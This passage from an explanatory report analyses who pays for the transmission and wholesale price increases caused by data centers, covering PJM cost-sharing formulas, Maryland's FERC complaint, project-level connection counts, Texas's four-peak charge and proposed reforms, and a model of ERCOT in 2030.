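The main objection comes from the "beneficiary pays" principle, because customers whose demand has not grown also benefit from the work. A household that uses no more power than before still benefits when the utility replaces the 50-year-old line that serves it. Stronger lines can also lower prices. When lines are too full to carry the cheapest power, utilities have to buy from more expensive plants nearby. The US Department of Energy estimated that this congestion added $12 billion to wholesale power costs in 2024 (Howland, 2026, *What can best ease transmission bottlenecks?*).

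Charging only for growth also raises a question of fairness between old and new customers. It gives existing customers first claim on the capacity already built and treats newcomers as the sole cause of any shortage. But households and data centers both draw power at the peak, and a cut in demand by either could make an upgrade unnecessary. An older factory would owe nothing for an upgrade while an identical new factory next door paid for all of it. Existing customers can argue that they have already paid for the older lines, but new customers start paying for those lines too. Comparing the $8.25 billion with the $3.12 billion leaves out those payments because it covers only new transmission.

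Growth is also difficult to measure. Peak demand depends heavily on the weather and, according to FERC, was lower in 2025 than in 2023 in MISO, ERCOT and CAISO. Comparing those peaks would show no growth on three of the four grids, although data centers were expanding quickly. Forecasts avoid this problem but include projects that may never open. Household growth is not always negligible either. US residential demand rose 2% in 2024 and commercial demand, which includes many data centers, rose 3%, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*.

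A mixed method would address some of these objections by charging the cost of expansion to customers whose demand grew and the cost of replacement to all customers according to use. In the earlier hypothetical, households draw 5,000 megawatts at the peak, other businesses draw 4,000, and data centers grow from 1,000 to 3,000. Suppose the utility then spends $600 million on expanding its network and $400 million on replacing old equipment.

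| Method | Households | Other businesses | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All costs by current use | $417 million | $333 million | $250 million |
| All costs by growth | $0 | $0 | $1 billion |
| Expansion by growth, replacement by use | $167 million | $133 million | $700 million |

The mixed method still depends on someone deciding which spending is expansion. If a utility replaces a worn-out line with one twice the size, engineers can estimate what a same-size replacement would have cost and count the rest as expansion, but utilities and data center companies have reason to dispute the estimate. Higher equipment prices, which Brattle believes account for most of the recent rise in transmission investment, complicate it further because they raise the cost of both replacement and expansion.

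Applying a mixed method to the four grids would greatly reduce the households' estimated overpayment. The Columbia figures imply that $19 billion of the $34.2 billion paid for work unrelated to growth. If that $19 billion were divided using the shares in the example before the data centers grew, with households owing 50%, other businesses 40% and data centers 10%, the cost attributed to households would rise from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion, and their overpayment would fall from $12.5 billion to about $3 billion. Other businesses would have overpaid by about $4 billion. The data centers' shortfall would grow from $5.1 billion to about $7 billion, because they would also owe part of the cost of the replacement work.

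## The Mid-Atlantic grid, where connection costs are shared across states

Feng and You's published totals combine four grids, so they can't show who paid for any particular line. PJM's territory covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, and public filings there make it possible to follow a project from a utility's first proposal to the customers who pay for it. PJM divides its territory into zones, each served by one transmission owner or a group of affiliated owners. All the zones share the cost of large regional lines, but each usually pays alone for connections to the data centers within it.

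### The formula for regional lines

A regional line in PJM is one that operates at 500 kilovolts or more, or a pair of 345-kilovolt circuits between the same two substations, according to a notice from the PJM Transmission Owners (2026). The formula for regional lines built to keep the grid reliable appears in FERC's *Order on Tariff Revisions* (2026). PJM divides half of the cost by each zone's share of peak demand. It divides the other half by a model of how much each zone uses the line. In simplified form:

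Zone's charge = ½C × (L ÷ sum of L for all zones) + ½C × (fL ÷ sum of fL for all zones)

C is the line's annual charge and L is the zone's peak demand. The distribution factor, f, is the fraction of an extra megawatt delivered to the zone that would flow over the new line. It is usually higher for zones closer to the line.

Suppose PJM plans the hypothetical $1 billion line, with its first-year charge of $120 million, as a 500-kilovolt line because of data centers in northern Virginia. The peaks and flows below are invented, but the peaks are realistic in size.

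| Zone | Peak demand | Modeled flow on the line | Demand half | Flow half | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 24,000 MW (16%) | 4,800 MW (80%) | $9.6 million | $48 million | $57.6 million |
| Maryland | 12,000 MW (8%) | 600 MW (10%) | $4.8 million | $6 million | $10.8 million |
| New Jersey | 9,000 MW (6%) | 90 MW (1.5%) | $3.6 million | $0.9 million | $4.5 million |
| All others | 105,000 MW (70%) | 510 MW (8.5%) | $42 million | $5.1 million | $47.1 million |

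If the New Jersey zone has 2 million households and they pay half of the zone's charge, each household pays about $1.13 in the first year. Four-fifths of that comes from the demand half of the formula, which does not depend on where the line is or who needed it.

One transmission line adds little to a New Jersey bill, but PJM approves many at a time. Utility Dive reported that in 2024 Maryland's ratepayer advocate objected to PJM's plan to spread about $5.1 billion in costs, mainly for data center growth in northern Virginia. If PJM divided all of those costs in the same proportions, the New Jersey household would pay just under $6 a year.

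PJM updates the demand shares every year, using each zone's peak in the 12 months to October 31, which reduces the delay between a data center's opening and the rise in its zone's share. The updates do little to change how costs are shared. If data centers added 10,000 megawatts to the Virginia zone's peak and nothing else changed, New Jersey's part of the demand half would fall from $3.6 million to about $3.4 million.

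PJM uses other rules for smaller reliability projects. It divides the cost of some lower-voltage projects, generally those above $5 million, entirely by modeled flow, so neighboring zones may still pay a share. The host zone alone pays for projects under $5 million, separately planned circuit breakers and some lines of 200 kilovolts or less. Those three groups made up 219 of the 388 projects in the plan that PJM's board approved in February 2026, though probably a much smaller share of the money.

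### Maryland's complaint

In May 2026 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's residential customers, asked FERC to declare PJM's rules for these reliability projects unjust and unreasonable. The office estimates that projects from PJM's last three regional plans, designed mainly for data centers in other states, will cost Marylanders $1.6 billion over ten years, according to Utility Dive. If households pay half of that, each of the state's roughly 2.4 million households would pay about $33 a year. The office wants the zones that host the data centers to pay instead.

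Maryland is more exposed to these shared costs than New Jersey because it borders the largest cluster of data centers in the world. Lines that bring power to northern Virginia also carry some of Maryland's power, so Maryland owes a larger part of the half of the cost that is divided by power flow. But the flow model measures who uses a line, not who made it necessary. If Maryland's existing lines were adequate until Virginia's demand grew, Maryland customers pay for a replacement they didn't need.

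The best argument for PJM's method is that a 500-kilovolt line strengthens the whole network and may serve it for 50 years, during which flows will change in ways nobody can predict. FERC accepted the formula in 2013 as a way of roughly matching costs to benefits. In its *Motion to Dismiss, Conditional Motion to Intervene, and Answer* (2026), PJM asked FERC to dismiss Maryland's complaint. The utilities that own the lines, not PJM, hold the right to propose new rules for dividing the costs.

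In April 2026 those utilities proposed a different split for some projects in a new long-term plan, with 15% of the cost divided by demand and 85% by modeled flow. Relying more on modeled flow lowers charges for distant states but can raise them for a neighboring state. In the example, New Jersey's charge would fall from $4.5 million to about $2.6 million, while Maryland's would rise from $10.8 million to $11.6 million because its share of the flow is larger than its share of demand.

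### Counting connections project by project

Besides regional lines, the costs include a substation for each large data center and a line linking it to the existing network. In *Connection Costs*, a policy brief for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Jacobs (2025) tried to find every such connection project that utilities in seven PJM states added to the regional plan in 2024.

Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the group, started with the slides that utilities present at PJM's monthly planning meetings. A utility first describes a need, such as a new customer's request for power, and gives it a tracking number. It later presents the equipment it will build and the expected cost, and the project receives another number, which appears in PJM's regional plan and in the calculation of the utility's federal transmission rate. *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills. We Have the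 Receipts* (Jacobs, 2025) gives the example of a customer in Maryland that wanted 300 megawatts as soon as possible. The utility planned two pieces of work for it, at $20.8 million and $14.6 million, and both appeared in the 2024 regional plan.

Jacobs counted projects that served a single large new customer and found 130 of them, with a total cost of $4.36 billion.

| State | Projects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
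| Virginia | 60 | $1,988 million |
| Ohio | 37 | $1,300 million |
| Pennsylvania | 16 | $492 million |
| Illinois | 3 | $239 million |
| West Virginia | 2 | $216 million |
| Maryland | 4 | $108 million |
| New Jersey | 8 | $15 million |

The Union of Concerned Scientists later raised its 2024 total to $4.6 billion because utilities had increased some estimates and added work. It also found $3.1 billion in projects for 2025 and another 102 projects that had no cost estimate yet. It calculated that those would add $4.3 billion at the average of about $42 million each.

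Utilities described only six of the 130 projects as paid for by the customer, so they passed on the cost of the other 124, or about 95% of the projects. Because the list shows the cost of those six as zero, the entire $4.36 billion is for the other 124, and nobody can tell from the list how much data centers paid for their own connections.

The utilities' slides don't always name the customer, and Jacobs notes that it was "often identified as a data center". Some customers may be factories or warehouses. The customers in 43 of the 130 projects asked for less than 50 megawatts, and the smallest request was for 5. Those 43 projects cost about $151 million, so excluding them would lower the total by 3.5%. The larger customers are more likely to be data centers, though a big factory can also use more than 50 megawatts.

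The $4.36 billion is the amount utilities planned to invest, not what customers paid in 2024. At the 12% first-year rate used for the hypothetical line, it would add about $520 million to bills in the first year that all the projects were in service. Utilities may cancel projects if a data center withdraws.

Customers in the host zone pay for these connections, so a household in New Jersey pays nothing for a substation in Virginia. But some zones cross state lines. American Electric Power's zone, for example, includes affiliated utilities in Ohio, West Virginia, Kentucky, Indiana and other states. About $1.25 billion of the Ohio total is for projects in that zone, so West Virginians may be paying part of the cost of connecting data centers in Ohio. This could be one reason Feng and You found such large cost increases in West Virginia.

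### The gap between federal and state regulation

Until recently, a typical new data center used less than 10 megawatts and connected to the local, lower-voltage network. State rules cover those connections, and utilities usually charge a customer directly for an unusual one. A data center that needs 300 megawatts has to connect to the high-voltage network. Federal rules cover that network and treat its lines as equipment that everyone uses, even when a line leads to a single building.

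The Union of Concerned Scientists describe a process in which no regulator asks who caused the cost:

1. The utility presents its plan to PJM for information only. PJM doesn't have to approve it.
2. The utility adds the project to its federal formula rate, along with its spending on storm repairs, old equipment and everything else. FERC's formula has no separate category for connections to retail customers.
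3. The state commission receives one combined transmission cost and divides it among customer classes. It has the authority to charge data centers more, but the figures don't show which costs they caused.

*Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), a paper from Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, identified the same gap six months earlier. Utilities have little reason to close it, because if a data center pays for its substation in advance, the utility can't add the substation to its rate base and earn a return on it.

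Better records would solve part of the problem. In its June 2026 order, FERC told PJM to show that it gives states enough information on data center costs to assign them "as they see fit". A state commission could use such records to make a data center pay for the connection it needs in that state, but not to refuse a share of the cost of a regional line. States cannot move costs to customers in another state, as the Maryland Office of People's Counsel points out in *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order*. For example, New Jersey households would still pay for lines in Virginia even if New Jersey set very strict rules for its own data centers.

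### What data centers pay once they open

Utilities and data center companies object that looking only at the cost of a connection leaves out the transmission charges data centers pay once they start operating. Beer and colleagues add that these charges help pay for the existing grid.

Virginia is the best place to test this argument because it has the most data centers and the largest total on Jacobs's list. Dominion Energy's zone accounts for 58 of the state's 60 projects and $1.97 billion of the cost, or about $236 million in the first year. Data centers in Virginia drew 5.8 gigawatts in 2024, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *State Corporation Commission Must Set Fair Rates and Protect Virginia Residents* (2025), which is about a quarter of the roughly 24-gigawatt peak in Dominion's zone. If data centers pay for transmission in proportion to their demand, they already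 cover about a quarter of the connection costs, leaving $1.5 billion for everyone else.

Applying Virginia's share to all seven states reduces the $4.36 billion to about $3.3 billion. This favors the industry, because data centers make up a smaller share of demand in the other six states.

The reduction will be larger if the new data centers open as planned. The 58 customers in Dominion's zone asked for about 8,200 megawatts in total. If they use all of it, data centers will account for about 43% of the zone's peak, and other customers will owe about $1.1 billion of the $1.97 billion.

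The new data centers would also pay a share of the cost of older lines. At the national average of just under 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, transmission in a zone that uses a little over 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year costs roughly $1.8 billion. Adding the $236 million for connections brings the total to about $2 billion. The new data centers would account for a quarter of peak demand and pay about $520 million, more than twice the yearly cost of connecting them. On this estimate, other customers in the zone would save money.

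That result leaves out regional lines. If the same data centers also caused the $5.1 billion in disputed projects, Virginia's share under the invented percentages would add about $294 million a year. The data centers would then pay about $590 million toward $530 million in new costs, which is close to breaking even. If only half the requested demand appeared, they would pay about $340 million, and other customers in the zone would cover the remaining $190 million.

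These estimates are rough, and charging the new data centers for all of the regional lines overstates their share of the cost, since older data centers need the lines too. But the estimates show that the industry's argument could be right for Virginia as a whole, but wrong if data centers open late or use less power than they requested. The argument is weaker for other states, because households in Maryland and New Jersey help pay for the regional lines but get little benefit from the new data centers' payments, most of which stay in Virginia.

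The Union of Concerned Scientists also doubts that the payments reach households. Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility, told state regulators that it uses revenue from data centers to lower rates only for its largest class of customers. In that case, households pay part of the connection cost and get none of the extra revenue, at least until regulators update the share each class pays.

Utilities have offered protection against a different risk, that a data center closes early or never opens. In Illinois, ComEd proposed that new data centers put down a security deposit, while Microsoft opposed a requirement to sign binding commitments to cover the costs it causes, according to Jacobs (2026), in *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*. A deposit protects other customers against that risk, but it doesn't change how they share the cost of a data center that succeeds.

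Charging data centers directly could also cause problems if they were exempted from ordinary transmission charges in return. They would then pay for their own substations but contribute nothing toward the older grid they rely on. Concentric Energy Advisors' *The Risks of Cost Shifts in Serving Large Loads* (2026) warns against relying on direct assignment alone.

### Equipment that serves other customers

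The industry also argues that some of the new equipment benefits other customers. A substation built for a data center may later supply a nearby suburb, and a second line into an area makes outages less likely for everyone there.

Jacobs tried to exclude such projects, and *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?* (Jacobs, 2026) claims that the listed facilities have no use other than to connect data centers. Dominion's records give this some support. When Virginia's regulator ordered the company to identify projects needed solely because of data centers, Dominion listed about half of some 200 planned transmission projects, according to *Under pressure from the SCC, Dominion reveals the true cost* (Route Fifty, 2024). That is well above the 58 on Jacobs's list, although the two lists cover different periods. Dominion named another two or three dozen projects that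 served both data centers and other customers.

Mixed projects therefore made up 19% to 26% of the projects Dominion linked to data centers. If Jacobs had wrongly included the same proportion, and half of their cost was for other customers, his total would fall by $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion. That probably overstates the reduction, since he was looking for projects with a single customer.

Some entries on the list look like broader grid upgrades. Two groups of upgrades in Ohio, which Jacobs links to one request for 720 megawatts, cost $578 million. That is about $800,000 per megawatt, compared with $118,000 for the Maryland connection. Upgrades that large probably strengthen the surrounding network, though much of the benefit may go to other data centers nearby.

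Subtracting the full $0.6 billion from the original $4.36 billion, and then the quarter that data centers already pay, leaves about $2.8 billion. Neither objection comes close to eliminating the cost to other customers at today's levels of demand. Only the future payments toward the older grid could eliminate it.

### Why the totals don't match Cornell's

Feng and You also found that customers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania help pay for upgrades in Virginia, but they and Jacobs measured different things.

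| | Union of Concerned Scientists | Cornell |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Seven states in PJM | Four grids, including PJM |
| Year | 2024, with a later figure for 2025 | 2025 |
| Spending counted | Connections for single large customers | New transmission for all customers |
| How costs are linked to data centers | The utility's description of each project | Probably growth in demand |
| Data centers' ordinary payments | Not subtracted | $3.12 billion, reported separately |
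| Cost linked to data centers | $4.36 billion for 2024, later $4.6 billion; $3.1 billion for 2025 | $8.25 billion |

Adding the totals would count some projects twice. A substation that Dominion planned in 2025 could be part of both the $3.1 billion and the $8.25 billion. Using only Jacobs's 2024 figure wouldn't reliably avoid the problem, because Feng and You may have assigned the same project to a different year.

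Jacobs's $4.36 billion is the full cost of the connections, before data centers pay any ordinary charges. Its nearest equivalent in the Cornell study is therefore the $8.25 billion, not the $5.13 billion that data centers had not paid. If data centers paid 38% of the $3.1 billion for 2025, the same share as in the Cornell study, other customers would be left with about $1.9 billion.

Jacobs's count is easier to check, since anyone can look up a project by its number and dispute whether it belongs on the list. But it leaves out regional lines, which are the main way costs cross state borders in PJM. Feng and You's approach can include those lines, but it requires judging how much of the need for each line comes from data centers.

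## Texas, where charges depend on a few peak hours

ERCOT operates within one state, under a single regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, while PJM covers many states. Bennett and Piracci (2026) explain that Texas spreads the cost of bulk transmission across the whole ERCOT system, so a household in Houston helps pay for a line to a data center near Abilene. A large customer's share of that cost depends on how much power it draws during four 15-minute intervals a year.

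### The four-peak charge and how to avoid it

The four intervals are the ones with the highest demand on the system in June, July, August and September. The method is known as 4CP, for four coincident peaks. Demand in those intervals sets the charge for the following year, as Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* describes:

Yearly charge = C × (customer's average demand at the four peaks ÷ system's average demand at the four peaks)

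C is the yearly cost of the whole transmission network. The energy vendor NuWatt Energy puts the 2025 charge at $66.76 per kilowatt of peak demand. With a system peak of about 83 gigawatts, that comes to roughly $5.5 billion. A user that normally draws 100 megawatts could pay very different amounts:

| Behavior at the four peaks | Average demand counted | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at 100 MW every time | 100 MW | $6.68 million |
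| Cuts to 10 MW at three peaks and misses one | 32.5 MW | $2.17 million |
| Cuts to 10 MW at all four | 10 MW | $0.67 million |

The user that cuts its demand during all four peaks avoids 90% of its charge, about $6 million, although the intervals total only one hour. Nobody knows in advance which intervals will count, so it has to cut more often. If it cuts for three hours on 20 afternoons, it forgoes 5,400 megawatt-hours and saves about $1,100 per megawatt-hour. By comparison, wholesale power in ERCOT averaged $37 per megawatt-hour between May and October 2021.

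The network costs the same as before, so everyone else pays the $6 million. One user's savings add only about 20 cents a year to the bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and draws twice its average demand at the peaks. But many users save this way. ERCOT expected a little over 4,000 megawatts of demand response in the summer of 2026, including cryptocurrency miners switching off, according to Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* (2026). If all of that came off the four peaks, other customers would pay about $255 million more a year, and the same household would pay about $8 more. That is an upper estimate, because some of these users would switch off when power is expensive even without the transmission charge.

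Households use about a third of ERCOT's electricity but pay 49% of transmission costs in the territory of CenterPoint, the Houston utility. Air conditioning probably explains much of the gap, though NuWatt Energy blames large users that avoid charges by switching off at peak hours. Households draw far more than their average on hot afternoons, so they would pay more than their share of energy use even if no factory or data center ever switched off.

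The four-peak method assumes that a customer that stays off the grid during the grid's busiest hours should need less of the grid. The commission's staff doubts that this still holds. In a March 2026 draft report, staff found that some large industrial users avoid the charge without a matching reduction in the costs they cause, according to Mondaq's *Request For Comments On Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026). Even if a 100-megawatt site stays off the grid during the peaks, its line has to carry 100 megawatts on the other days of the year.

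Solar power has weakened the case further. The grid is now most strained when net load, the demand left after wind and solar output, is highest, often around sunset. Consultants for ERCOT found that the four-peak charge drives most demand response in Texas but does not correspond to the highest net-load peaks (*Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response*, 2026). ERCOT slides by Butler, in *Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, show that between June and September large flexible users cut their demand sharply from early afternoon, when solar output is still strong.

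Kury warns that data centers may learn to avoid the peaks as crypto miners have. It is uncertain how many will. A miner loses little by stopping, while a data center that serves a bank or a hospital cannot just shut down, although it could run on its own generators for an hour or two. So far, large users as a group have not avoided rising charges. Oncor, the state's largest transmission and distribution utility, reports that large commercial and industrial customers' share of its transmission costs rose from about 19% in 2021 to 26% in a recent filing, according to Kovaleski in *Oncor analysis projects $1.2B in Texas residential transmission savings over 10 years*. The increase doesn't show whether their payments kept pace with their demand.

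### The regulator's review

A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, required the commission to review the four-peak method and amend its rules by December 31, 2026. In May, staff outlined changes meant to protect households and small businesses (Webb, 2026, *Texas regulators pitch grid cost revamp for data centers*), and the commission published a formal proposal in July. In late November, staff filed further edits that would replace the four peaks with twelve, one for each month (Ring, *Latest Texas PUC Staff Transmission Cost Recovery Rules Would Make Explicit*). Staff had not yet issued a draft for adoption, with about five weeks left before the deadline. In September, the commission adopted a separate rule on how large customers connect to the grid (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

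With twelve peaks, a 100-megawatt user that cut to 10 megawatts only during the four summer peaks would average 70 megawatts and reduce its charge by 30% instead of 90%. It could still save 90% by cutting its use at all twelve, but it would have to predict peaks on winter mornings as well as summer afternoons, and each cut would save about a third as much.

The change would also help households even if nobody avoided the peaks, because summer air conditioning would count for less. If the system averages 83 gigawatts over the four summer peaks and 70 over all twelve, a data center that always draws 100 megawatts would pay about $7.9 million a year instead of $6.7 million.

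A minimum bill would do more to prevent avoidance. Under the July proposal, a large customer tells the utility how much power it wants, and that contracted demand sets a floor on its bill (Masum, *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?*, 2026). Switching off at the peak would not take the bill below the floor. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Project No. 58000 Proposal for Publication* (2026) would also require utilities to update each customer class's share every year, which would shorten the delay in updating it.

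REPAIR, a group made up of Base Power, Octopus Energy and Tesla's Texas retailer, wants households to be able to avoid the peaks too. Its *Comments of Retail Electric Providers for Affordable Innovative Rates* recounts that when Texas adopted its method, homes had no smart meters that could record their demand at a particular moment. The group estimates that exposing small customers to peak pricing would return more than $250 a year per household. That looks high for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, which owes only about $183 a year for transmission at the 2025 rate. Any savings would also raise other customers' bills at first, since the cost of the existing lines would not change. A household without a battery or a smart thermostat could end up paying more.

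### A model of the Texas grid in 2030

Lingdong Zhou, Wenjia Xia and colleagues at Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies modeled how much future data centers could add to household costs in Texas. Their November 2026 paper, *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, covers 371 announced projects that would total 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, a little under half of ERCOT's 2025 peak. The researchers assumed the sites would run at about 90% of capacity around the clock, and simulated May to October using the demand and weather of each year from 2019 to 2023.

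The researchers estimated wholesale prices and transmission charges separately. For wholesale prices, they used a computer model to find the cheapest combination of new power plants, batteries and lines, then compared the resulting prices with those on a grid without the data centers. With 2023 weather, the average price rose 43%, from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour, which adds 1.124 cents per kilowatt-hour.

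For transmission, they placed the same demand on a synthetic network that resembles the Texas grid and simulated the failure of its lines and transformers one at a time. Wherever the data centers newly caused an overload, the researchers priced an upgrade. The total came to $32.42 billion, or $2.719 billion a year at an 8% return over 40 years. Spread over about 119 gigawatts of demand at the four peaks, this is $22.78 per kilowatt. A household whose demand at the peaks is twice its average then pays:

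$22.78 × 2 ÷ 8,760 hours = 0.520 cents per kilowatt-hour

The two parts add up to 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, 68% from wholesale prices and 32% from transmission. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $16.44 more each month, $11.24 for power and $5.20 for transmission. The total from May to October would be about $99. The transmission charge would continue through the winter, but the researchers did not estimate winter wholesale prices.

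Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range of results:

| Case | Increase per kilowatt-hour | Increase per month at 1,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, 2023 weather | 1.64 cents | $16.40 |
| Weather of 2019 to 2023 | 1.28 to 2.26 cents | $12.80 to $22.60 |
| New gas plants allowed beside data centers | 0.92 cents | $9.20 |
| Data centers left out of the base for sharing transmission costs | 1.87 cents | $18.70 |
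| Gas price 50% lower | 1.11 cents | $11.10 |
| Gas price 50% higher | 1.56 cents | $15.60 |

Letting developers build gas plants beside the data centers makes the largest difference. In the main case, gas capacity can grow only where gas plants already stand, which excludes the sites of 35% of the data centers' demand. Lifting that limit cuts the wholesale part from 1.124 to 0.463 cents, but the transmission part only from 0.520 to 0.453, because the network must still keep working when a line fails. These reductions depend on land, permits and fuel supply being available at those sites, and on gas plants costing no more there than elsewhere.

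Higher and lower gas prices both reduce the increase because the researchers excluded the part of any price above ERCOT's cap of $5,000 per megawatt-hour, and the amount they excluded varies from case to case. In the model, new plants recover much of their construction cost in the few hours when prices exceed the cap. The excluded amount averages $15.95 per megawatt-hour across the five weather years, or about 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is nearly as much as the main result.

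The researchers separately modeled ERCOT's practice of raising prices as reserves run low. The wholesale part was then 0.81 cents with 2023 weather and 2.34 to 2.89 cents with weather from the other four years. The main result also assumes that customers use the same amount of power at all hours. Weighting prices by when existing customers use power raises the wholesale part from 1.124 to 1.53 cents. Both tests suggest that 1.64 cents is too low for a typical summer if all the projects open.

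### How many of the projects will open

The main result depends on every announced project being built and drawing its power from the grid. By June 2026 ERCOT was tracking more than 438 gigawatts of requests from large users, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026), and by August the total was 474 gigawatts, more than five times the record peak. Reaching 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, less than a tenth of either total, would still take nearly 8 gigawatts of new data centers a year. In June ERCOT expected large users, including data centers and crypto miners, to add only about 2.2 gigawatts in the year to September.

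ERCOT's planners discount uncertain projects heavily. In the *2025 RTP Economic Analysis Update* (2025), they counted contracted demand in full but only about 28% of the data center demand based on a letter from a utility executive. About 8 of the 38.9 gigawatts already operate, so if 28% of the rest opened, the total would be between 16 and 17 gigawatts.

If only part of the announced demand were built, the increase in wholesale prices would not shrink in proportion. In the model, half of the announced demand still adds 0.71 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a quarter adds 0.67. Once the grid needs new power plants, prices have to rise enough to pay for them, whether it needs a few or many. The researchers measured these increases against a grid whose other demand stays at 2019 to 2023 levels. If new homes and factories would have required new plants anyway, part of the increase would have happened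 without the data centers.

The model reproduces past average prices well, although it smooths out brief spikes. For May to October 2021, it gives $37.5 per megawatt-hour, against an actual $37.0. The transmission estimate is less certain. The wholesale price model represents only broad corridors, and the new lines it adds cost $0.14 billion a year, compared with $2.719 billion in the detailed network. The detailed figure is more realistic because it includes the backup capacity a grid needs when equipment fails. However, it comes from an artificial network, and one round of upgrades still left 143 overloads.

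### The payments toward older lines

In the main case, data centers pay about $0.82 billion of the $2.719 billion yearly cost of the new lines, or 30%. Feng and You found that data centers on the four grids they studied paid 38% of the transmission cost attributed to them. The Texas model leaves out delays in updating shares and avoidance of the peaks, so pooling alone can produce a shortfall as large as the one in the Cornell study.

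But the 0.520 cents covers only the cost of new lines. If data centers drew about 36 gigawatts at the four peaks, as they do in the model, they would also pay 30% of the existing network's cost, or about $1.7 billion a year at 2025 rates. With the $0.82 billion, they would pay about $2.5 billion toward the $2.7 billion of costs they caused. Most of the increase in household transmission charges would disappear if data centers kept running through the peaks.

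| Data centers at the four peaks | Household's monthly increase, new lines only | Household's monthly increase, old and new lines |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | $5.20 | $0.60 |
| Cut demand by 90% | $7.20 | $6.50 |
| Pay nothing | $7.50 | $7.50 |

The first and last figures for new lines come from Zhou and Xia's results, and the others are rough calculations from the 2025 rate. They assume that avoiding the peaks would not reduce the need for new lines. If it did, the middle row would be lower.

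Oncor's analysis, released on November 11, included the sharing of old costs. It estimated that residential transmission costs would fall by about $35 a year per household with $33 billion of investment, 60 gigawatts of new large users and the commission's proposed reforms. In its case with 35 gigawatts and $24 billion of investment, the saving was $15.50. Oncor earns a return on the lines it builds, so it has an interest in finding that costs would fall. Still, the method used for the table gives a fall of about $24 for 60 gigawatts, so the $35 estimate is plausible if that much demand arrives and pays for its peak use.

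No rule for dividing transmission costs would remove the wholesale part of the increase. If data centers paid for every new line in the main case, the household's increase would fall from $16.44 to $11.24 a month. Building fewer lines could make the wholesale part larger. When the researchers allowed new plants and batteries but no new lines, the yearly investment needed to serve the data centers rose from an average of $4.54 billion to $16.7 billion. For a power retailer in the model, the new lines saved $7.35 per megawatt-hour in wholesale costs and added $2.60 to $3.30 in transmission charges.

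## Higher wholesale prices as a second route to household bills

Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the added household cost in the Texas model. They reach households because the utilities that serve households buy power in the same market as data centers. In PJM, data centers also raise the capacity price, which generators receive for being available when demand is highest.

### How one buyer raises the price for all

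In a wholesale market, the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers from generators first and works upward until supply meets demand. The last offer it accepts sets the price for every generator. When demand grows, the operator has to call on plants that cost more to run.

Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculate a plant's running cost as follows:

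Cost per megawatt-hour = (fuel burned per megawatt-hour × fuel price) + operation and maintenance + pollution permits

By this measure, the average coal unit cost $31 per megawatt-hour to run in 2025, the average gas unit $47 and the average oil unit $356. Gas units ranged from $14 to $558, partly because some burn far more fuel than others for the same output.

Suppose a region has one 500-megawatt coal plant, one 400-megawatt gas plant and one 100-megawatt oil plant. A new data center draws 30 megawatts around the clock.

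| | Ordinary hour | Tight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Demand without the data center | 600 MW | 880 MW |
| Price without the data center | $47 | $47 |
| Demand with the data center | 630 MW | 910 MW |
| Price with the data center | $47 | $356 |
| Added cost to other customers | $0 | $271,920 |

In the ordinary hour, the gas plant has spare capacity, so the price stays the same. In the tight hour, demand rises by 3.4%, the oil plant has to start, and the price rises more than sevenfold. Producing the extra power costs only $4,500, but total payments to generators rise by $282,600 because the coal and gas plants also receive the new price of $356. If one hour in a hundred is tight, the average price rises from $47 to about $50, or 6.6%.

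Real markets have many more plants, so prices usually rise in smaller steps. How steeply they rise can matter more than how much demand is added. HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026) describes a model by Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang. In the model, Texas receives about 40% less data center demand than Virginia and the Carolinas, yet its economy loses twice as much output from higher power prices.

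Full transmission lines can also raise prices in one area but not another. Suppose a city uses 290 megawatts of coal power, which it imports at $31 over a line that can carry 300. A 30-megawatt data center then opens in the city, raising demand to 320 megawatts, and the last 20 have to come from a local gas plant at $47. Everyone in the city now pays $47, while the price outside stays at $31.

Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California measured this effect at individual points on the grid. According to *Don't blame the data centers*, they found that the congestion part of the local price rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the year after a location's first data center opened. The average increase across all openings was $1.45.

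Congestion also has other causes. When no available plant can relieve an overloaded line, PJM applies a penalty, $2,000 per megawatt-hour by default, that feeds into the price. These penalties accounted for 45% of the rise in PJM's energy price between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to the August 2026 *Market Monitor Report* from Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets. Lines in northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley" were overloaded for several hours on May 26, but most overloads on 500-kilovolt lines happened during a January winter storm. In 95% of the 500-kilovolt cases, PJM had itself lowered the line's limit, a practice the monitor criticizes.

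### Estimates for 2025

According to CBS News, Feng and You estimated that data centers raised 2025 wholesale prices by almost 20% in California's southern Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Kantra puts the increase at 15% in Virginia and reports no clear increase in New York and New England, which have few data centers.

The October 2026 revision of the Dallas Fed paper also finds a 15% increase in northern Virginia. Nationally, Kay and colleagues put the increase at 6.9% by 2025 and expect it to reach 12.3% by 2028 in their preferred scenario.

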